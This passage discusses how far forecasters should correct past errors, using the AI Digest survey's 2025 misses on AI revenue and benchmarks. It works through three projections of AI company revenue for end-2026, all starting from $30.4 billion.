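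The result depends on how much luck varies from year to year. If the year's luck were typically 3 points instead of 10, the best share to correct would be 67%, and a full correction would be much better than none. Nobody has enough years of AI forecasts to know which figure is closer to the truth.

It also matters which forecasts a correction applies to. In 2025, the AI Digest respondents were too low on revenue and Cybench but too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. Raising every forecast by the same amount would have improved the first two but made the other two worse.

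A forecaster should correct mistakes with a known cause in full, for example by replacing the survey's outdated revenue figure with a current one. The survey also expected revenue to grow 3.4 times when it actually grew 4.8 times, and how much of that error to correct in the next forecast is much less clear. Starting from $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, the old growth rate gives $103 billion for the end of 2026, correcting 42% of the growth error gives about $119 billion, and correcting all of it gives about $144 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached $105 billion by late summer, without counting xAI. The uncorrected forecast is therefore almost certainly too low, and the full correction may be the closest of the three here.
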